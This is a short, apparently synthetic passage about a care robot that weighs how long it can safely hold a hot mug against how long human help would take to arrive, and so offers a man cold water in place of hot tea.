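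Before a robot picks up a mug of hot tea for a man, a useful record might state that at 10:58 his sister is available to answer calls until noon but can't steer the arm, that the nearest person is forty minutes away, and that the robot can hold a hot mug safely for 60 seconds. The robot's software could compare those 60 seconds with the forty minutes it would take someone to arrive, and offer him cold water instead.
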